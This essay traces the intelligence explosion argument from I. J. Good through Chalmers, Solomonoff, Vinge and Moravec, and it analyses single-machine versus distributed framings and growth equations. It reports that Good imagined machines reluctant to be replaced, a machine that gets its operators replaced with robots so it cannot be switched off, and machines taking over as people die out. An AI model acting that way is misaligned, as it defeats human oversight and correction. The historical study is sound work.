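# The single-machine framing of the intelligence explosion argument since 1965

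## The argument, and four senses in which it can be about one machine

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence grows very fast because machines improve machines. The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He was speculating about computers that nobody knew how to build. AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentions systems that help write the code for new AI systems, find faster ways to multiply matrices and run experiments meant to improve other models.

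Writers often present the argument as a story about a single machine, in which a program slightly cleverer than its makers improves itself and soon far surpasses everyone. Others have described a similar acceleration in a research community, an industry or the whole world economy. The difference matters in practice. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that if one machine becomes far more capable than everything else, its preferences could largely determine the future of life that began on Earth. If many projects share the gains, each well-designed machine improves the outcome only in proportion to its share.

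### The argument, premise by premise

Good's reasoning takes up three sentences in the original. Line by line it goes roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far outdoes even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines.
4. Those machines can design better ones again, and the improvement keeps going.
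5. Therefore, once an ultraintelligent machine exists, machine intelligence explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good added a corollary, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

Line 3 doesn't specify what "better" is measured against. The definition only makes the machine a better designer than any human, but the explosion requires it to design something better than itself. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, closed this gap by arguing that if people built the first machine, then a better designer than people can improve on the best machine people could make, and so can improve on itself.

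Another difficulty, which bears more on the number of machines, is that Good compares the machine with one person at a time, but teams design computers. A machine could be a better designer than any single engineer and still design worse than the thousands of engineers who together produced it. Good's phrase "far surpass" may cover the difference. Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) kept the two comparisons apart. One of its milestones was a machine with about one human's problem-solving capacity in certain fields. Another was a capacity near that of the whole computer science community, which Solomonoff expected people to reach in not much more than ten years by building ten thousand copies of the earlier machine.

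Line 4, the repetition, is only implicit in the original passage, as Ord notes, and Chalmers wrote it out as a mathematical induction. In his version, AI₁ is the first machine more intelligent than any human, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. AI₂ is a machine that AI₁ creates and that exceeds AI₁ by at least δ, and the series continues in the same way. If every machine in the series can make the next, and does so, some later machine will exceed the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Chalmers attached the phrase "absent defeaters" to each step because a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention could stop the series at any point.

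The argument depends mostly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thought this was the most promising claim for an opponent to attack. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or might correlate poorly with skill at design. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. Even over endless generations, those gains compound to only about 21%, so no explosion follows although every machine is better than its maker. Thorstad objects at much the same point in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that Chalmers and other defenders have not supported the growth assumptions they need.

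Chalmers also restated the argument without the word "intelligence". This version requires only that some capacity rises together with the ability to create systems that have more of it, and that other capacities people care about rise with it too. His example is programming ability. Chalmers has individual systems in mind, but a laboratory of people and programs can also write software, and could use that ability to become better at writing it.

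### What "the first" machine settles

The word "first" in the title and the corollary marks the moment from which people no longer have to do the designing. It leaves open whether the growth after that moment happens in one machine or many.

Good used the plural in his abstract: "Later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had remarked that if the machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. Chalmers's induction also leaves the number of machines open. Each AIₙ₊₁ is *an* AI that some AIₙ creates, so every premise would still hold if AI₁ had forty successors, all working for different owners.

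### Four claims that share a phrase

When a writer says that the explosion happens to one machine, the claim may be about how the machine improves, where the next machine comes from, who keeps the gains, or who ends up in charge. One of these claims can be true while another is false, as a simple hypothetical can usually show.

Self-modification means that a machine changes its own program or hardware. For example, ten thousand firms could run accounting software that rewrites its own code, and share the improvements with each other. Each copy would modify itself, but none would design a successor, no firm would stay ahead for long, and nobody would gain power over the rest.

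A lineage is a series of machines in which each designs the next. Suppose that one machine designs a better one, which designs a third, and the manufacturers sell every design to whoever will pay. None of these machines changes its own code. Locality is the claim that gains stay inside one project and that this project then outgrows the rest of the world. It is false of this lineage because the gains reach all the buyers.

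Locality requires neither self-modification nor a lineage. A laboratory might have a hundred thousand AI assistants that run experiments, while human engineers design each new model and publish nothing. If the experiments are good enough, the laboratory might out-produce everyone else, even though no machine has rewritten itself or designed another. The laboratory could still be subject to a government with the power to close it.

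In that last respect it falls short of a singleton. Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It may contain many different independent agents with goals of their own. Bostrom allowed that a singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic or even a self-enforcing moral code that everyone comes to follow. A world republic that countries formed by treaty would be a singleton without any self-improving machine, lineage or runaway project.

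In each of these cases one claim is true and the other three are false, so none of the four entails another. They may still be linked by cause and effect. Yudkowsky gave a deliberately extreme example: if some simple trick yielded superintelligence and molecular manufacturing five seconds after its discovery, rivals would be unlikely to find it within the same five seconds, and the discoverer would probably become a singleton. He did not find a trick that powerful plausible. The example shows that the link depends on very large and very fast returns. A critic can accept that machines will rewrite themselves but deny that the returns will be nearly that large.

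Some authors merge two of the claims on purpose. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" both for an AI that edits its own files and for an AI that builds a new system. Yudkowsky listed an AI that rewrites its code alongside one that writes a successor, builds a better chip factory or earns money for more server time. This seems harmless when the question is how fast capability rises. Yudkowsky was also careful to write "agency" where "agent" might suggest a single intelligence, and explained that he usually uses the singular for the thing that explodes because he expects large returns.

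Merging self-modification with locality is riskier, because competitors may be able to copy the changes a system makes to its own code. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes, the economist Robin Hanson describes a scenario he disputes, in which an AI system becomes able to modify its own mental architecture usefully, and soon afterwards the system and its small team outperform the rest of the world at key tasks of theft or innovation. The proposed mechanism is a big innovation in software architecture that quickly leads to several related ones. An argument for locality would have to show that such innovations exist and that outsiders cannot obtain them in time.

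### Other things that could grow

Several candidates besides a single machine fit the general idea of growth that feeds on itself.

An intelligence explosion could happen in a population of AI researchers. Solomonoff describes a computer science community, partly human and partly artificial, that expands because money buys more machines to join it. No individual member has to become cleverer. An explosion could also happen in a laboratory whose staff, models, computers and unpublished results improve together.

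Chip development could accelerate even if machines became no more intelligent. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and treats it as logically independent of the intelligence explosion. Suppose that processor speed doubles every two years and that human-level AI systems take over the design work. After the next doubling, the designers run twice as fast, so the following doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, with the infinite series of doublings taking four years in total.

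The largest candidate is the world economy. Yudkowsky insisted that a general economic speedup is a different thesis from the intelligence explosion. He pointed to a model by Hanson in which computers running emulations of human brains replace skilled labour. World output then doubles on a timescale of months, although the model includes no agent smarter than an existing human. The distinction is central to whether the argument involves one machine, though it may matter little to someone interested mainly in how quickly the world changes.

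### The arithmetic of growth

A single equation covers the growth patterns that come up in these debates. Write A for the size of whatever grows, t for time, and k for a positive constant:

dA/dt = kAʳ

The left side is the speed at which A grows. The exponent r describes how strongly that speed depends on A's current size. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2ʳ.

With r = 1, the speed is proportional to A, so A grows exponentially, like a savings account at fixed interest, with a constant doubling time of about 0.69/k. With r between 0 and 1, A still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

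With r above 1 each doubling takes less time than the last. This is hyperbolic growth, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The simplest case has r = 2 and k = 1, with A = 1 at the start, so that dA/dt = A². Dividing both sides by A² and integrating gives −1/A = t − 1, where the starting value fixes the constant. Rearranged, this is

A = 1/(1 − t)

which is infinite at t = 1. The table compares it with exponential growth from the same starting point and at the same initial speed.

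| Time t | Exponential, dA/dt = A | Hyperbolic, dA/dt = A² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.72 | infinite |

The hyperbolic column doubles after half a unit of time, then after another quarter, then after another eighth, as in the speed explosion. The two columns stay close for much of the interval, so rough early data could easily fit both.

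Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the real quantity to become infinite. He treats the date when the formula reaches infinity as a sign that something outside the model must come to dominate before then. A hyperbola may still describe a large part of the rise better than an exponential does.

The choice of A also matters. Economists measure world output in money, but no agreed unit exists for a machine's intelligence. If one researcher's scale is the logarithm of another's, exponential growth on the second scale is linear on the first. Chalmers conceded that such a rescaling can make his argument fail, so he restricted it to measures that match ordinary intuitions about intelligence. Ord points out that hyperbolic growth is less affected by this rescaling in one respect, because if a quantity becomes infinite at t = 1, its logarithm also becomes infinite at t = 1.

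The equation also treats improvement as continuous, whereas a lineage improves in steps. Ord calls the length of one step the generation time. Suppose that each generation adds A² to A and takes exactly one year. Starting from 1, the yearly values are 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This growth is faster than any exponential, but with a fixed generation time A remains finite in every year, however steeply the gains rise. A can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Real generation times depend on what is being improved. Ord estimates that an AI can redesign the software scaffold around itself in seconds, that better methods for the main training run take months, and that a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades. He expects the very short loops to run out of gains soon if nothing else improves, because each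 changes only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research.

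## 1959 to 1965: what I. J. Good wrote, and where one machine enters

Good described machines that design better machines at least twice before his famous 1965 passage, near the end of a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958 and in a 1962 essay. The reasoning is much the same in all three texts, but the number of machines varies, and so do Good's reasons for caring about it.

### The IBM lecture

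Most of the lecture is about the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would form concepts without detailed programming. Good was unsure how far this work had progressed, because Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems and nobody had properly reported the experiments.

*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) considers the consequences of success only in its closing paragraphs. Once people had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over every problem in science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Good thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, so he wanted people to give them the aim of serving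 humans.

Good did not say how much better the second machine would be than the one that designed it, or whether it would design a third. His reason to expect a sudden change concerned size. He thought that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to some "critical size". If so, people would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having "a great many exceedingly good ones". He valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers because he expected them to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

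The change is sudden because a machine just short of the critical size is of little use. Usefulness would therefore jump at that size even if machines grew steadily and none helped to design another. In Good's account, the jump also ends with a great many machines, and he gave no sign of expecting one of them to stay ahead of the rest.

The mathematician John von Neumann had already linked a critical size to an explosion. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, writing online as lukeprog (2012), quotes lectures from December 1949 in which von Neumann discussed automata that build other automata. The process degenerates below the critical size but can "become explosive" above it, with each automaton producing others that are more complex and have greater potential. Von Neumann's explosion involves many automata from the start. Good cited von Neumann in his own lecture on a different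 subject, building reliable systems out of unreliable parts, and it is unclear whether Good knew this passage.

Good discussed self-modification elsewhere in the lecture, in a passage on learning. He said that any "organization" with an aim learns if it changes its procedure in response to experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method of making these changes may also improve, which he called learning of type II, and so on for higher types. He also imagined an automaton that could detect when it had found a better way of classifying its experiences, then reward itself by reinforcing whatever had worked. It could therefore improve without producing any outward response. Good did not connect these ideas to the intelligence explosion, which he discussed several pages away, though a reader who knows the later literature might expect self-modification to drive it.

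### The 1962 essay: several machines that act as one

The essay came out in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of "partly baked ideas" that Good helped to edit. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and only a million of those years involved human forms, so Good thought the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, people could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton or better. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design one that was larger and far more economical.

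At this point, Good was describing an explosion in science. He expected giant strides every month in fields such as medicine, and explained in a note that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever developed. He preferred machines as the cause, but he also described an explosion that machines would not lead. If machine intelligence proved to have a ceiling, which he thought unlikely, the main hope of an explosive development would lie in specially bred men and women, who might even find a way past the ceiling.

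Good then considered how several intelligent machines would work together. Human committees have to communicate through speech, which is slow. He thought it would be economical for machines to communicate well enough to act as a single machine. The machines would suggest the method themselves, and he presumed the organisation would be hierarchical. He also expected low-grade robots whose "brains" would probably sit in the main machines, in continual contact with their bodies. This was the context of his remark that tight enough communication would make the number of machines a matter of definition.

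The remark affects the other senses in which an explosion can be about one machine. If a machine designs a second one and connects it to itself by a very fast link, the result can be counted as two machines, which form a lineage, or as one machine that has modified itself by adding hardware. By Good's criterion, which description applies depends on the quality of the link. The criterion is much less useful for deciding who is in charge, because two machines can exchange information very fast and still have conflicting aims.

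In the next paragraph of the essay, Good came close to using this point himself. He wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one. His solution was to let it improve itself, for example by becoming larger. He proposed self-modification to get around the machine's reluctance, and did not claim that a machine could get further, or go faster, by altering itself than by designing another. The solution may not work for every machine, since one attached to its present character might refuse to be changed as well as replaced.

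Enlargement might also have limits. In a note, Good wondered whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons, real or artificial, would have organisational problems it could not overcome and become "mentally unbalanced", just as businesses and countries can be too large. That would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are. He preferred other explanations, such as that a larger head might make people top-heavy, which would matter little for a machine. But if the worry about organisation were sound, it would apply as much to a group of linked machines as to a single machine that kept adding parts.

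Good then wrote that he wanted the world to end up with just one "futuristic oracle", controlled by the United Nations, because otherwise the machines might come into conflict. He would have had little reason to state this preference if he had thought that one machine was bound to win. In Bostrom's terms, the United Nations, rather than the oracle, would be the singleton, provided that it really could control the oracle and prevent rivals from appearing.

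Good also suggested that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines could meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He called this a possible route to world government.

Good was probably joking in part, but if the scenario is taken seriously, it depends heavily on the word "presumably". In the IBM lecture, he had wanted people to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. A machine built to serve Americans and one built to serve Russians might have the same reasons for conflict as their governments, and a satellite link would not remove them. The scenario needs a further assumption that Good did not state, such as that very intelligent machines tend to agree, or that each would see a merger as better for its own side than a stand-off.

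### The 1965 paper and its proviso

Good drafted the 1965 paper not long after the essay. He based it on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and finished the first draft in April 1963. Most of the paper is a theory of how the brain stores memories and meanings. He discusses the intelligence explosion in a short passage near the beginning and a few lines in the conclusions.

Good opened the paper by writing, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Later in the paper he remarked that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that machines might solve problems "created by microbes and men" as well as those they created themselves. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, thinks Good had the nuclear arms race, pollution and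 war in mind. Good did not list those dangers, but in a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat quotes, he described the line as words from the Cold War. By then he suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent machines from taking over. In 1962, by contrast, he had expected the machines of rival countries to join up.

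Good called the first machine of this kind "the last invention that man need ever make", but only on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later authors often dropped this condition. Good also dropped it in his conclusions, where he wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make because it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

The condition is somewhat circular because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. It would have to be fairly cooperative before they had a reliable way to control it, and Good did not say how to make a machine docile. The condition also covers only the first machine. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he declined to guess, so a method of control that worked on the first might fail on a successor with a quite different design.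 Either every later machine would also have to be docile, or the first would have to find a method of control that worked on all of them.

In this paper, Good returned to the problem of a machine that is reluctant to design a better one. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refused because it did not want to be put out of a job. He thought this difficulty could be overcome, because such a machine could add new equipment and so "gradually improve itself out of all recognition". As in 1962, the change is to hardware, and the passage does not mention a machine rewriting its own program. The neural network he had in mind would alter its own connections as it learned, but he discussed that as education. A machine that had changed out of all recognition might also count as its own successor, so the paper does not distinguish self-modification from a lineage of machines any more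 clearly than the essay does.

Good's "machine" was a collection of devices. He expected electronic components to work perhaps a million times as fast as neurons. But the human cortex has about five billion neurons working in parallel, far more parallelism than computers then had, so he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel". Its core would be a very large artificial neural network. The artificial neurons might carry tiny short-range radio transmitters and receivers, and two of them would connect by tuning to the same frequency. An ordinary electronic computer would handle the more formal operations, and the machine would also control an information-retrieval installation costing millions of dollars. Good was less sure that the machine needed a parallel design than that it needed a good command of language, because neurons are unreliable and the brain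 may depend on redundancy that a machine with reliable parts could do without.

All this equipment forms one machine by the standard of the 1962 essay, because its parts communicate closely. Good also remarked that his theory of the brain would suit any big communication network whose connections look partly random, such as human society. This tempted him to believe that a very wide class of machines might behave intelligently if they had enough interconnections. He drew no conclusion about societies, but someone who accepted the theory would need a further reason to say that only a single installation, and never a network of separate computers and people, could become ultraintelligent.

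Good expected that, until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual work would come from people and computers in very close partnership. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman had suggested to him in 1946 that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper", and Good thought a chess player could already do so quite effectively. The computer would do routine calculation quickly and accurately, while the person supplied imagination. Such a partnership could presumably help to design better computers, which would strengthen the partnership. Good did not consider whether an intelligence explosion might begin this way, and in his account the partnership contributes to later developments mainly by attracting research grants.

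### What more money or a better design would buy

Good gave several estimates of the returns to building larger or cleverer machines. His 1965 paper responded to B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. In his 1962 essay, he had put the extra cost of the corresponding step, from a baby to the baby Newton, at only a small percentage.

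Good did not derive either figure. The essay relies on the comparison with evolution, and the 1965 paper contains a similar thought. Good considered a baby's first familiarity with objects and sounds more remarkable than anything later in its intellectual development. If so, he wrote, most of the struggle would be to build a machine with the intelligence of an ape. That would make the distance from ape to genius fairly short. But evolutionary time may be a poor guide to engineering effort. Good himself had called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" in the IBM lecture. Even if doubling the cost did turn a machine of ordinary ability into an ultraintelligent one, he gave no reason to think that the next doubling would bring as large an improvement.

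Good separately suggested that a well-designed machine with a billion components might be as capable of learning to be ultraintelligent as a carelessly designed one with ten trillion, or 10,000 times as many. If the first ultraintelligent machine were carelessly designed, it could design a far cheaper successor, which many buyers might be able to afford. Good did not connect the 10,000-fold figure with the explosion. Designers could also make this saving only once, because a well-designed machine has much less waste to remove.

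Good used the economist John Maynard Keynes as a unit of value to judge whether an ultraintelligent machine would justify its expense. C. F. Carter had estimated that Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good thought that a million times as much, a "megakeynes", might not be an extravagant value for the machine. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, far less than the hundred billion dollars he allowed for simulating every neuron in a brain at ten dollars each. A one-in-a-billion chance of gaining a megakeynes would repay a stake of one millikeynes on average.

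That calculation counts only the favorable outcomes. Good noted that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. He also valued a single machine by its benefit to the whole world. He did not estimate how fast total output would grow, or ask how many owners would share the gains.

### Whether one project pulls ahead

Locality, the idea that one project outgrows its rivals, is missing from all three texts. The IBM lecture ends with a great many good machines, and in the 1962 essay America and Russia each have one. In the 1965 paper, Good wrote of what "man" would need to invent, so there are no rival projects for the first one to outgrow.

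The prices may help explain why Good wrote so readily of one machine. An ultraintelligent machine costing $100 million or more would be a national project, and there would be few of them at first. But a high price alone would not give the first owner a lasting lead, because another large state could pay it too, and Good expected the machines to design cheaper ones.

An argument for locality could start from Good's remarks on communication. If machines work better when linked, the owner of the largest linked group has an advantage and can use it to add more machines. Good never drew that conclusion. In his example the link is between two rival states, so neither keeps the benefit to itself.

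Soon afterwards, in a 1966 text that lukeprog quotes, a writer named Cade described a race with a winner. Cade argued that any major nation led by a superior, unemotional intelligence would quickly rise to world domination. Other nations would have to surrender control to machines of their own or submit to nations that already had. The result would be "a single supreme central authority", which Cade regarded as a dictatorship. Good's merged oracle would have comparable reach, but he welcomed it and expected it to arise by agreement. Cade's argument also works without an intelligence explosion, because the winning nation's advantage comes from better political and economic decisions, which don't require its machine to design another.

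Good wrote about control again in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970). In the abstract, he mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerised international cooperation, and suggested that people should start an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. Two passages from the paper, both quoted by lukeprog, describe how things might go wrong. In the first, people plan to cut off a machine's power if it misbehaves, but the machine recommends its own operators, advises paying them well and eventually replaces them with robots. In the second, machines take over and people die out, and a "society of machines" continues in a complex way with perhaps no conscious being to take an interest. Since the first passage concerns one installation and the second a whole population of machines, Good's fear of losing control did not depend on there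 being a single machine.

### The dates

Good attached dates to most of these expectations. In the lecture he estimated 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which gives a range of roughly 13 to 30 years from December 1958.

| Text | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture of December 1958 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1972 to 1988, with 1978 as the central guess |
| Essay of 1962 | The explosion in science and the single oracle | 1978 |
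| Paper of 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not within the twentieth century |
| Paper of 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | Within a few decades |

The estimate in the lecture applied only if someone built such a brain in the next hundred years, which Good considered more likely than not. He seems to have given up on 1978 by the time he drafted the 1965 paper. There he wrote that what people and computers achieved together by about 1980 would probably encourage large grants for further development. In the essay, the American and Russian oracles would already have merged by about 1980.

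No ultraintelligent machine had appeared by 1978 or by the end of the century. In December 1997, when the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 trillion operations a second, Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* was still an attempt to calculate when computers would have enough raw power to match a human brain.

The missed dates count against Good's view of how hard the first ultraintelligent machine would be to build. He had identified the early stages, up to the lizard or the ape, as most of the work, but he allowed far too little time for them. The missed dates don't test the explosion argument, which concerns what happens after such a machine exists. Nor do they show that his forecast was unreasonable, since he said only that the machine was more probable than not.

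He did better on method, as Barrat points out that the artificial neural networks Good favoured went on to do useful work in speech recognition, financial modelling and robot control. The 1962 essay also contains a more modest forecast. If machine intelligence did have a ceiling, people might have to be satisfied with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information. These would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the results would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people.

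## 1983 to 1993: Solomonoff's growth model and Vinge's four routes

Good never said how fast machines would improve once they took over the design work. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, who worked mainly on the mathematics of learning from data, calculated an answer using equations that describe a community of human and artificial researchers. By then Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had begun to write about a similar event, which he called the "singularity". Vinge came to think it could start in several ways, one of which was Good's.

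### A community that buys new members

Solomonoff did list a machine that improves itself among his milestones and called it a critical point, though the attempts so far had gone badly. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early all-purpose reasoning program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several problem areas, but it had not found good rules of thumb for its own operation.

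Solomonoff based his calculation on copying and on the price of hardware, which was halving about every four years. Self-improvement plays no part in it. The first intelligent machine would be expensive to train, but its owners could cheaply transfer the contents of its memory to the next one. People could therefore buy more and more artificial computer scientists, who would help to make hardware cheaper still. He expected the number of copies to reach ten thousand this way, although he had defined the corresponding milestone as "a machine".

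The model has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, with the human community as 1. The amount of computing that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is the rate of spending. If R = 1, a year's budget at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff chose A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that people working alone would halve the price of computing every four years, and a community twice as large would halve it every two years.

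The second equation can be rewritten as dx/dt = Acx. Dividing the first equation by this gives dc/dx = R/(Ac), which integrates to R(x − 1) = A(c² − 1)/2. Substituting for Rx in the first equation then gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic. Solomonoff published times to infinity of 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. An exact solution gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years, so his figures are negligibly too long. Cutting the budget R from 1 to 0.01 makes the time to infinity less than five times as long.

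He considered R = 0.1 in most detail. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring this down to $100 million by about 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the infinity around 2036, provided that somebody had also worked out the software. The model gives these values along the way:

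| Community size, c | Years from the start | Computing per dollar, x | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2 years |
| 10 | 9.8 | 87 | 5 months |
| 100 | 10.9 | 8,700 | 2 weeks |

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. The model is weak support for that estimate, because the community reaches 100 times its original size only six weeks before the infinity, when the price of computing is halving every two weeks. Past price reductions had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he admitted that confidence in undiscovered successors was a kind of faith. Even a very large research community would need time to build factories. By Ord's reasoning about generation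 times, the curve should bend well before prices halve every two weeks. Growth to two or three times the original community would require much less from the hardware industry.

The model also gives no project a lasting advantage. Solomonoff wrote of what "we" spend and mentioned no rivals, and cheaper computers benefit anyone who buys them. Sandberg (2009) points out in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that the model covers one field of research, although such cheap computing would probably affect the rest of society profoundly.

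After the final corrections to the paper, Solomonoff came to believe that multiplying a machine's capacity by n would multiply its scientific productivity by much more than n, which favours a single large machine. Human scientists have to put their ideas into words, but the parts of one machine could share everything in detail. A smaller machine might therefore match the computer science community.

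His evidence was that human scientists who communicate well achieve far more together than scientists who work separately. This supports the value of fast communication, which ten thousand linked computers could also have, as Good had suggested in 1962. It also conflicts with the "stepping-on-toes effect", a common assumption in growth economics that Ord describes. Under this assumption, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output because they duplicate each other's work. In 1985 there were no artificial scientists on which to test either view.

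### The four-year sum

The simplest version of this acceleration does not appear in Solomonoff's paper. It is Chalmers's speed explosion, in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the total S is

S = 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …

Half of S is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is S without its first term, 2. So S − S/2 = 2, and S is 4 years.

In this version, a fixed group of researchers runs faster, whereas Solomonoff's community gains members and needs a budget for them. The sum also assumes the researchers get no benefit from a doubling until it is complete. If their hardware improved continuously, their speed V would follow dV/dt = (ln 2/2)V² and reach infinity after about 2.9 years.

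A small delay that thinking cannot shorten changes the result much more. Suppose that every doubling also requires six months to build and equip a factory. The first ten doublings then take about nine years, and later ones take a little over six months each. Growth is still exponential and very fast by ordinary standards, but it never becomes infinite. The researchers need not be one machine, because a thousand competing firms would get the same total if they all did their research on the latest computers.

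In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec applied similar mathematics to the whole world. He let W stand for "world knowledge" and assumed that each addition to W multiplies computer speed V, so that V = e^W. When people work unaided, W rises steadily and V grows exponentially. When computers do the research, W rises at a rate equal to V, so dV/dt = V² and V reaches infinity at a finite date. Adding a steady human contribution changes the early part of the curve, but V still reaches infinity at a finite date.

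Moravec thought V = e^W was surely too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. In a weaker version, the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to W, so total computing power is W² and the infinity remains. This cannot be a model of a single machine, because the number of computers grows.

Moravec refined the result in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). If knowledge x grows at a rate equal to a power of x above 1, it becomes infinite at a finite date, and lowering the power towards 1 only delays that date. If the rate is x(1 + log x), knowledge grows much faster than exponentially but stays finite at every date. Ray Kurzweil, in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, found it hard to justify a power above 1 on theoretical grounds. The equations can't settle that disagreement,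 because Moravec assumed the power rather than measuring it.

### Four ways to begin

Moravec named his equations after Vinge, although Vinge's main essay on the subject contains none. By his own account, in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In a short article in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, he predicted that people would soon "create intelligences greater than our own", and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He thought the prospect already troubled science fiction writers, who could no longer write realistically about an interstellar future.

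He developed the idea ten years later for a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described the singularity as a point at which existing models of the world must be discarded, and its cause as the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. He would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. It might come about in four ways:

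- People might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- The interfaces between computers and people might become so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the awake computer closely resembles Good's ultraintelligent machine. A network that wakes up could be one mind, but its parts would include millions of people and computers with different owners. Human-computer interfaces and biological enhancement could produce as many superhuman minds as there are people who use them. The *Whole Earth Review* version of the essay, Vinge (1993), *Technological Singularity*, uses the plural "entities" for networks that wake up. It is unclear whether Vinge or an editor changed the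 word from the singular, and neither form rules out several minds.

All four routes lead to the same acceleration. Vinge argued that once greater intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will probably include the creation of still more intelligent entities in even less time. He compared this with the rise of humans. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, but people can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Computers that simulated results much faster than people can would bring another change of that size. The analogy makes a large increase in speed plausible, but it gives no reason to expect a single machine, because human thought evolved in a whole population.

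Vinge also said that there would be no singularity if people could not automate the design of complex hardware. Performance would level off and nothing would wake up. The result might look like a golden age, but it would be the end of progress. He therefore shared Good's view that the explosion depends on automating design, though he allowed that enhanced people might be among the designers.

### Why Vinge thought it unavoidable

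Vinge believed that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands and fears the danger. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it would only ensure that somebody else achieved it first. He thought competition would also favour more dangerous designs, because rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able.

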